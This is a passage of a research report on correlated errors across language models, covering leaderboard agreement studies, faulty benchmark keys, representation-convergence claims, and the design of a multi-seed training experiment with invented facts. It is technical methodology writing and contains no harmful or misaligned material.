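Before instruction tuning, pairs of models from different developers were barely more alike than chance would predict. After tuning, every pair was more alike, and the Falcon transformer was more similar to other developers' models than to Falcon's Mamba model. Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers fine-tune on similar instruction data, though greater confidence after tuning could contribute. The highest value in the table is no higher than the one that shared difficulty alone produced in the invented quiz. These figures can't be compared with the kappa of about 0.5 between Pythia runs, because that was calculated with a different formula on different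 questions.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. Among the questions that both models got wrong, it counts how often their wrong answers matched. Shared difficulty has much less effect on this figure, because hard questions can make both models fail without making them choose the same wrong option.

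| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. With other features held constant, agreement was higher between models from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the architectures are public, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. Models of similar size also agreed more.

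After allowing for these features, the regression coefficients imply that if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement is about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 or 14 points higher on Helm. Shared developers and architectures account for only a small part of the gap between 42% and 13%, so most of it must come from something that affects nearly all pairs.

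Models from different developers may also not be independent. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Two Llama models with a known connection matched on 97%. Similar web data seems unlikely to produce such close agreement. An undisclosed connection or an error in the leaderboard's records could explain it.

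In a third dataset, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and found that the differences were strongly correlated between models. However, mistakes in the human ratings would also produce this correlation. If the human rating for one résumé is two points too low, two perfectly accurate models will both appear to rate it two points too high.

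Shared mistakes are a practical problem when one model checks another, because the checking model will mark them as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

### What could cause the shared mistakes

If overlapping web data causes the shared mistakes, models should make them before post-training and still make them when answering without a list of options. Models trained on different text should share fewer of them. Similarly, under the threshold account of facts, every large model should learn a misconception repeated on thousands of pages, and most should lack a fact that is rare everywhere.

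In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 openly published models to estimate 529 quantities that people can only guess at roughly, and measured the errors in powers of ten. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed this common tendency, the models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. The questions had no answer options, so tempting options can't explain this correlation.

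But Fortuna and Bertalanič don't attribute the correlation to web data, since the questions themselves could also mislead every model. They found no clear sign that models from the same family made more similar errors than other models, which conflicts with the developer effect in the leaderboard data. Averaging the answers of all 15 models left their overall bias unchanged, whereas it would have reduced independent biases by a factor of nearly four.

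Developers may also train a model on text written by another model. This should make models more alike after post-training, and most alike when one has been trained on the other's text. They should also share odd mistakes that are rare on the web. The increase in similarity after instruction tuning fits this explanation, but it fits shared instruction data written by people equally well. Distinguishing the two would require knowing which models were trained on text from which others.

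Faulty answer keys would have a different effect, because every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong and these models all appear to make the same mistake. The effect grows with accuracy because genuine mistakes become rarer. Suppose 5% of the keys on a four-option test are faulty and two models' genuine mistakes are unrelated. Among the questions that both models appear to get wrong, their answers match on about 37% if each makes genuine mistakes on 40% of the test, and on about 91% if each makes them on only 5%.

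Such faults are common enough to matter. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by language models to make the exam harder. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having a correct answer among the supposedly wrong options, compared with 10% in the original MMLU. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faults in older benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, pass into newer ones built from them. Faults seem to matter less in the estimation questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of those answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

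Tempting wrong options could also make more capable models agree more. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Lagos and Lima, a model that knows nothing about Australia might choose any of them, but one that knows a little will probably choose Sydney if it misses Canberra. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, gives this explanation some support, because models that missed a question tended to choose the same wrong option. On the Arabic questions, near-matches accounted for 34.4% of the errors and randomly chosen options for 26.9%. On the Amharic questions, where the models did little better than guessing, the errors were spread almost evenly.

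In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, questions from ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match because of the options alone. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted, with an average chance-corrected agreement of about 0.14. However, the baseline assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so questions that are hard for both models could explain some of the excess.

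Tieman and Markou also collected free writing from every model. They measured the similarity of two models' writing by how much compressing their texts together improved compression, which reveals shared phrases and patterns. After adjusting for letter frequencies, they found that agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar. The association remained after they controlled for capability. Since every pair answered the same questions, the difference suggests that some shared mistakes come from the models and not just from the test. Similar training text or learning from another model's output could produce this pattern.

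Even a preference for certain answer letters can make models' errors look related. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options and found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, followed the letters rather than the questions. The pattern mostly disappeared without one small Llama model.

Models from different developers do share errors, but the evidence that they share more as they improve is weaker than it looks. Faulty answer keys and tempting wrong options could each make shared errors more common on multiple-choice tests, even if the models had no more false beliefs in common.

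### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Models might also share mistakes because they organise information in similar ways internally. In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space. Under the hypothesis, a language model given captions and a vision model given the matching pictures should arrange their points in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable.

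*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the proposed mechanism. The similarity between two points should reflect how much more often the corresponding events occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 4%, the formula gives log 8, or about 2.1 nats. A model trained on either text or pictures could learn that dogs and leads go together.

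Maria Brbić's group at EPFL in Switzerland questioned whether the evidence for convergence was as strong as it seemed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Larger models represent each input with more numbers, which leaves more room for chance resemblances when the number of test inputs is limited. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 10-layer models have 100 such pairs and two 30-layer models have 900, so the best chance match tends to be higher for the larger models.

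The correction is to shuffle the inputs, so that each caption goes with the wrong picture, and compute the score again. After many shuffles, the researchers take a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. When the reported score is the best match over all layers, the researchers search for it again after every shuffle, which also corrects for depth.

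Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly similarity to the vision models rose with the capability of the language model:

| What the score compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall pattern of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
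| Overall shape after rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Which 10 points are nearest to each point | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The agreement about nearest neighbours remained, and it also appeared between language and video models. Models increasingly agreed on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle emphasised relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two spaces with the same overall shape must also have the same neighbours.

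Other critics object to the philosophical conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that the underlying events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may learn similar local structures but denies that this supports claims about a single underlying reality.

### Why similar representations need not contain the same facts

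Gröger and colleagues' main experiments compare language models with vision and video models, so they don't directly measure how similar two developers' language models are. Even if every input had the same nearest neighbours in two language models, the models could still give different answers. Suppose both place a minor Victorian engineer near other engineers from Yorkshire, and Leeds near Bradford. One could still give the engineer's birthplace as Leeds and the other as Bradford. The answer depends on small differences between nearby points and on how later layers turn those points into words, and a list of nearest neighbours leaves out both.

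If two models disagreed about a few rare facts, a score averaged over 1,024 inputs would hardly change, and neither would their average loss. Shared neighbourhoods could still make the models' mistakes similar in kind. Both would be more likely to confuse Leeds with Bradford than with Lima, and if Bradford were the only nearby city among the wrong options on a test, both might well choose it.

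## How to separate shared learning from run-specific content

Models from different developers differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of chance. A cleaner experiment would train several models with the same recipe and text, vary only the random choices, and test every model on the same questions. Researchers have already tried most parts of this experiment separately.

### The design

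The researcher starts by inventing several thousand facts, such as the birthplaces of people who don't exist, and mixing each into ordinary training text a fixed number of times. One group of 1,000 facts gets 10 mentions each, another gets 30 each, and so on up to 1,000 mentions.

The 16 training runs pair each of four sets of starting weights with each of four data orders. Unlike in the Pythia runs, the researcher has to cut the text into training sequences before shuffling, so that every run trains on the same sequences.

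To cover several loss levels, the researcher trains one such grid at each of three model sizes and saves checkpoints during training. Runs of the same size should have nearly the same loss at the same step, so comparing them at that step matches both their loss and the number of times they have seen each fact. Larger models usually reach a given loss after seeing each fact fewer times, so the researcher needs to compare sizes twice, once at equal loss and once at equal numbers of mentions. The researcher must measure every loss on the same held-out text, because the choice of text can change which of two models has the lower loss.

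Every run then takes one test of the invented facts and another of general skills.

### Three ways to score 60%

Suppose the test covers 1,000 facts and every run gets about 60% right. That score fits very different situations:

- Every run knows the same 600 facts.
- Each run knows each fact with probability 0.6, independently of the other runs.
- Every run knows the same 500 facts, no run knows another 300, and each run has an even chance of knowing each of the remaining 200.

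| Situation | Agreement between two runs | Chance-corrected agreement | Standard deviation of total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same facts | 100% | 1 | 0 points |
| Independent | 52% | 0 | 1.5 points |
| Mixed | 90% | 0.79 | 0.7 points |

In the independent case, both runs are right on 36% of the facts and both are wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52%. In the mixed case, they agree on the 800 settled facts and about half of the other 200, or about 90% of the total. Chance-corrected agreement in the mixed case is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.79.

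This version of kappa counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it, under the name error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results one model would have to copy from the other if it produced the rest at random with the same accuracy. A kappa of 0.79 therefore corresponds to copying 79% of the results.

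The last column of the table uses a formula that Jordan (2023) applied to image classifiers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. If facts vary independently, the variance in the number of facts a run learns is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the facts, where p is the share of runs that learn a given fact. The variance is 240 in the independent case and 50 in the mixed case, so the standard deviations are about 15 and 7 facts out of 1,000. For classifiers trained for long enough, the formula predicted a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value over 60,000 runs was 0.149. With much shorter training, the predicted value was 0.22 and the measured value was 0.56.

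In practice, total scores are not enough to distinguish the three situations. If five runs have a measured standard deviation of 0.7 points, the true value could be from about 0.4 to 2.0. Facts may also come in groups, as the memorised passages seemed to. If the 200 uncertain facts formed 20 groups of 10, and each run learned a whole group or none of it, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, higher than in the independent case, although two runs would still agree on about 90% of the facts. Comparing the answers fact by fact works much better. With 1,000 separate facts, a single pair of runs is enough to estimate the agreement to within about 3 percentage points.

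### What each explanation predicts

A single agreement figure for all the facts would still hide the lack of agreement beyond chance on the uncertain ones. In the mixed case, chance-corrected agreement is 0.79 overall but 0 among the 200 uncertain facts. If the 500 known facts are the common ones and the 300 unknown facts are the rarest, the runs agree only because they all learn common facts first. The researcher therefore has to calculate agreement separately for each frequency group.

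If models with the same loss have learned the same content, as the strongest reading of Betker's claim implies, agreement should be close to 1 in every group, even between a small model and a large one with the same loss.

The threshold account predicts that runs of the same size disagree mainly in the middle groups. Chance-corrected agreement there should be near 0 if luck determines which facts a run learns, and near 1 if features of the facts determine it. A result of 0.5 would mean both matter about equally.

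The grid can also show why runs learn different rare facts. If the cause is when each fact is mentioned during training, two runs with the same data order should learn the same rare facts, even if they started from different weights. If the starting weights make some facts easier to store, runs that share those weights should learn the same ones instead. If training amplifies every small difference, as in the butterfly experiments, runs that share only the data order or only the starting weights should overlap little more than runs that share neither.

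General skills could vary between runs differently from facts. If every run learns the same skills, the runs should solve mostly the same new problems. If whether a run learns a skill depends on chance, the runs should split into clusters, with some failing nearly every problem of one type.

### Noise in the measurement

Two runs can also appear to differ because the test is unreliable. Suppose a run answers correctly 90% of the time when it knows a fact and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and the researcher asks each question once. Two runs that know the same 600 facts would agree on 82% of the questions, and their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.63 instead of 1. Testing one model twice would give the same figures. In the mixed case, chance-corrected agreement would fall from 0.79 to 0.50. Dividing 0.50 by 0.63 gives 0.79 again, so testing each model twice is enough to correct for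 this noise.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using five seeds, and listed the problems that each resulting model solved in at most 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the lists from two different runs had an overlap of 0.751, measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists from the same model had an overlap of only 0.798, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between runs appeared without any difference in training. Chakma and colleagues project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

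For short factual answers, you can read off the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This takes less compute than repeated sampling and removes the randomness of sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method, and repeated sampling where probabilities aren't practical.

Probabilities still depend on how the researcher words the question. A run might complete "She was born in" correctly and fail on "Her birthplace is". *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which at least some pairs of paraphrases could reverse the ranking of models on 15 of 25 tasks. More questions don't necessarily help. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which analysed a measurement taken from models' internal activations, found that the interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test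 item. Each fact therefore needs several wordings, which should be the same for every run.

Models also gain and lose knowledge during training. *Signal and Noise* averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before comparing runs, and researchers could average each fact's probability in the same way.

### Guessing and memory

Models can sometimes guess invented facts. Gaber and colleagues made a second set of invented facts about people with ordinary names, and their models answered 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before seeing any mention of those facts. With the other set, models started at 34%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that real people with similar names, or the quality of the generated facts, caused the difference. Runs that guess the same answers would agree without having learned the facts. To prevent this, a researcher can draw each answer at random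 from a fixed list of towns. The researcher can also test the runs on a group of facts that never appear in training. If any run beats chance on that group, the questions contain clues to the answers.

The skill test has the opposite problem, because a run might have memorized an answer that it is supposed to work out. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, dealt with this by fine-tuning Pythia models on text about a small invented world. The text gave the home city of 400 people with made-up names, the country of each city, and the home country of 240 of the people. Yang and Park then tested the models on the home countries of the other 160, which required combining two facts. Across the ten Pythia seeds, scores ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. A run could also fail because it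 never learned one of the two facts, so a fair test should count only questions for which the run has learned both.

Grammar rules can also serve as skill items. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) generated text in 96 artificial languages and trained three GPT-2-sized models on each, varying the starting weights and data order. In one language, a model should prefer "He likes readingca bookob" to "He likes readsca bookob". Nobody writes such sentences on the web, so a model can learn the rule only from the training text. Each of the 34 grammar points has 100 pairs of sentences per language, which is enough for average scores but too few to measure agreement precisely. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval for chance-corrected agreement is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and with 100 it would be about twice as wide.

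### Splitting the variance

With repeated measurements, the researcher can divide the results into parts:

result = average + fact + run + (fact × run) + measurement

The fact term is how much better or worse runs in general do on a given fact, and the run term is how much better or worse one run does overall. The fact × run term is what a particular run knows or lacks beyond these two, so it is the run-specific content. The measurement term is whatever changes when the researcher tests the same run on the same fact again.

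Covariances are enough to estimate these terms. When two different runs answer the same question, their results can be related only through the fact, so their covariance estimates the variance of the fact term. Two answers from the same run also share the fact × run term, so the increase in covariance estimates the run-specific part. (The run term increases it too, but only slightly when total scores are nearly equal.) What remains is measurement noise. For the three situations above, with answers that are right 90% of the time for known facts and 10% for unknown ones, the variance splits like this:

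| Situation | Fact | Fact × run | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same facts | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Independent | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Mixed | 50% | 13% | 37% |

If we leave out the measurement column, facts account for 50/63 of the variance in the mixed case, the same 0.79 as before. When runs have equal accuracy, chance-corrected agreement equals the share of variance that facts account for.

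With only one answer per question from each run, you cannot separate the last two columns, fact × run variance and measurement variance. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had the same limitation in a similar analysis and could not separate the highest-order interaction from residual error. Once you have separate estimates, it is easy to plan a better test, because averaging ten independent answers per question divides the measurement variance by ten but leaves the fact × run variance unchanged.

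The grid divides the run-specific part further. Of the 120 pairs among 16 runs, 24 share their starting weights, 24 share their data order and 72 share neither. Suppose chance-corrected agreement, after correction for noise, is 0.79 for pairs that share neither and 0.95 for pairs that share their data order. Data order then accounts for (0.95 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about three quarters, of the run-specific variance.

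### How many runs it takes

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of average agreement, but not for deciding which facts are certain to be learned. With five runs, about 6 of the 200 coin-flip facts would appear in every run by chance, and about 6 would appear in none. A fact that 90% of runs learn would appear in all five 59% of the time. A researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that lacks such a fact.

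Sixteen runs are therefore enough to recognise the facts that a run has about an even chance of learning, but not those it is nearly certain to learn. The runs also include only four sets of starting weights and four data orders, which are small samples for estimating the effect of either.

Adding more questions doesn't make up for having too few runs. Five runs give ten pairs, but one faulty run affects four of them, however many facts the test covers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise an estimate from five models can be. It measured how consistently the models differed in safety across testing conditions and got 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

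The uncertainty should therefore cover both runs and questions. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for this, called the Multi-Bootstrap, along with 25 separately trained BERT models. The method resamples both the runs and the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. Doing this many times shows how much the result might change with other runs and questions. The method is for average scores. To use it for agreement between runs, the researcher has to leave out pairs in which the same run was drawn twice, because a run always agrees with itself.

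It also makes sense to test the analysis on synthetic data before paying for any training. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) did this for a study of models' preferences, using synthetic results with a known answer and the same number of models as the real study. Here, the researcher could simulate the three situations with 16 runs and check whether the analysis tells them apart.

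### The closest published experiment

Yang and Park's main experiment meets more of these requirements than any other published study found for this report, though it tests a skill rather than specific facts. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were never shown the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

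For 266 of the runs, they fine-tuned the checkpoint at which the held-out loss first reached 0.960. Accuracy on the mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45% (random guessing gives 6%). Runs that did well from this checkpoint also tended to do well from their final one (correlation 0.84), so the differences were not just due to where training stopped. However, some runs took 2.9 times as many steps as others to reach that loss, so matching the loss this closely meant that the amount of training no longer matched. This would be a serious problem for facts, because the slower runs would have seen every fact more often.

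Yang and Park also trained models on every combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. A seed's original performance didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its order did with other weights (0.02). Good results seemed to depend on the combination, but they trained only one model for each, so some of this apparent effect could be noise that repeating the same run would reveal. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) crossed the same two factors in fine-tuning, but found that some starting weights and some orders were generally better than others.

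In their most surprising result, a poor model trained to imitate a good one's next-token probabilities agreed with it more often on the most probable token, but still failed on the mixed questions after fine-tuning. Copying the good model's internal representations did improve the poor model. A full experiment should therefore repeat its skill test after fine-tuning, because differences between two runs may only appear then.

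### Comparisons that mislead

With only one seed per model size, you can't tell an effect of size from an effect of the seed. The same problem arises when comparing amounts of training data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a model's error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the amount of fine-tuning data increased. When the experiment was repeated with three new seeds, the average error stayed flat at about 0.04.

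Training runs with different seeds can still see the data in the same order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) used three seeds for each model, but these changed only the starting weights and not the data order, because the software never passed the seed to the data shuffler. The paper reports this and treats its measured spread as a lower limit. If the data order decides which rare facts a model learns, runs like these would agree far more than fully independent ones.

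Raw agreement overstates how similar accurate models are. Two runs that each get 95% of a test right will agree on 90.5% of it even if their mistakes are unrelated. That is slightly more than in the mixed case above, but chance-corrected agreement would be 0 here, compared with 0.79 there.

Chance-corrected agreement also depends on how many facts each run knows. If one run knows 60% of the facts and another knows 90%, they can agree on at most 70%, and their chance-corrected agreement can't exceed 0.29, even if the better run knows everything the other does. If only one run gets everything right, the figure is 0, and if both do, it is undefined. For very common facts, the number of disagreements is more useful to report.

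Counting models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as independent runs can overstate the evidence about the pretraining recipe. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pretraining seed explained 90% of the variance in results after fine-tuning when they used seven models chosen to range from the best to the worst, and 74% when they used 43 chosen at random. At 74%, ten fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model provide about as much information about the pretraining recipe as 1.3 independent runs. Ten copies could agree on almost every rare fact only because the model they came from had learned it.
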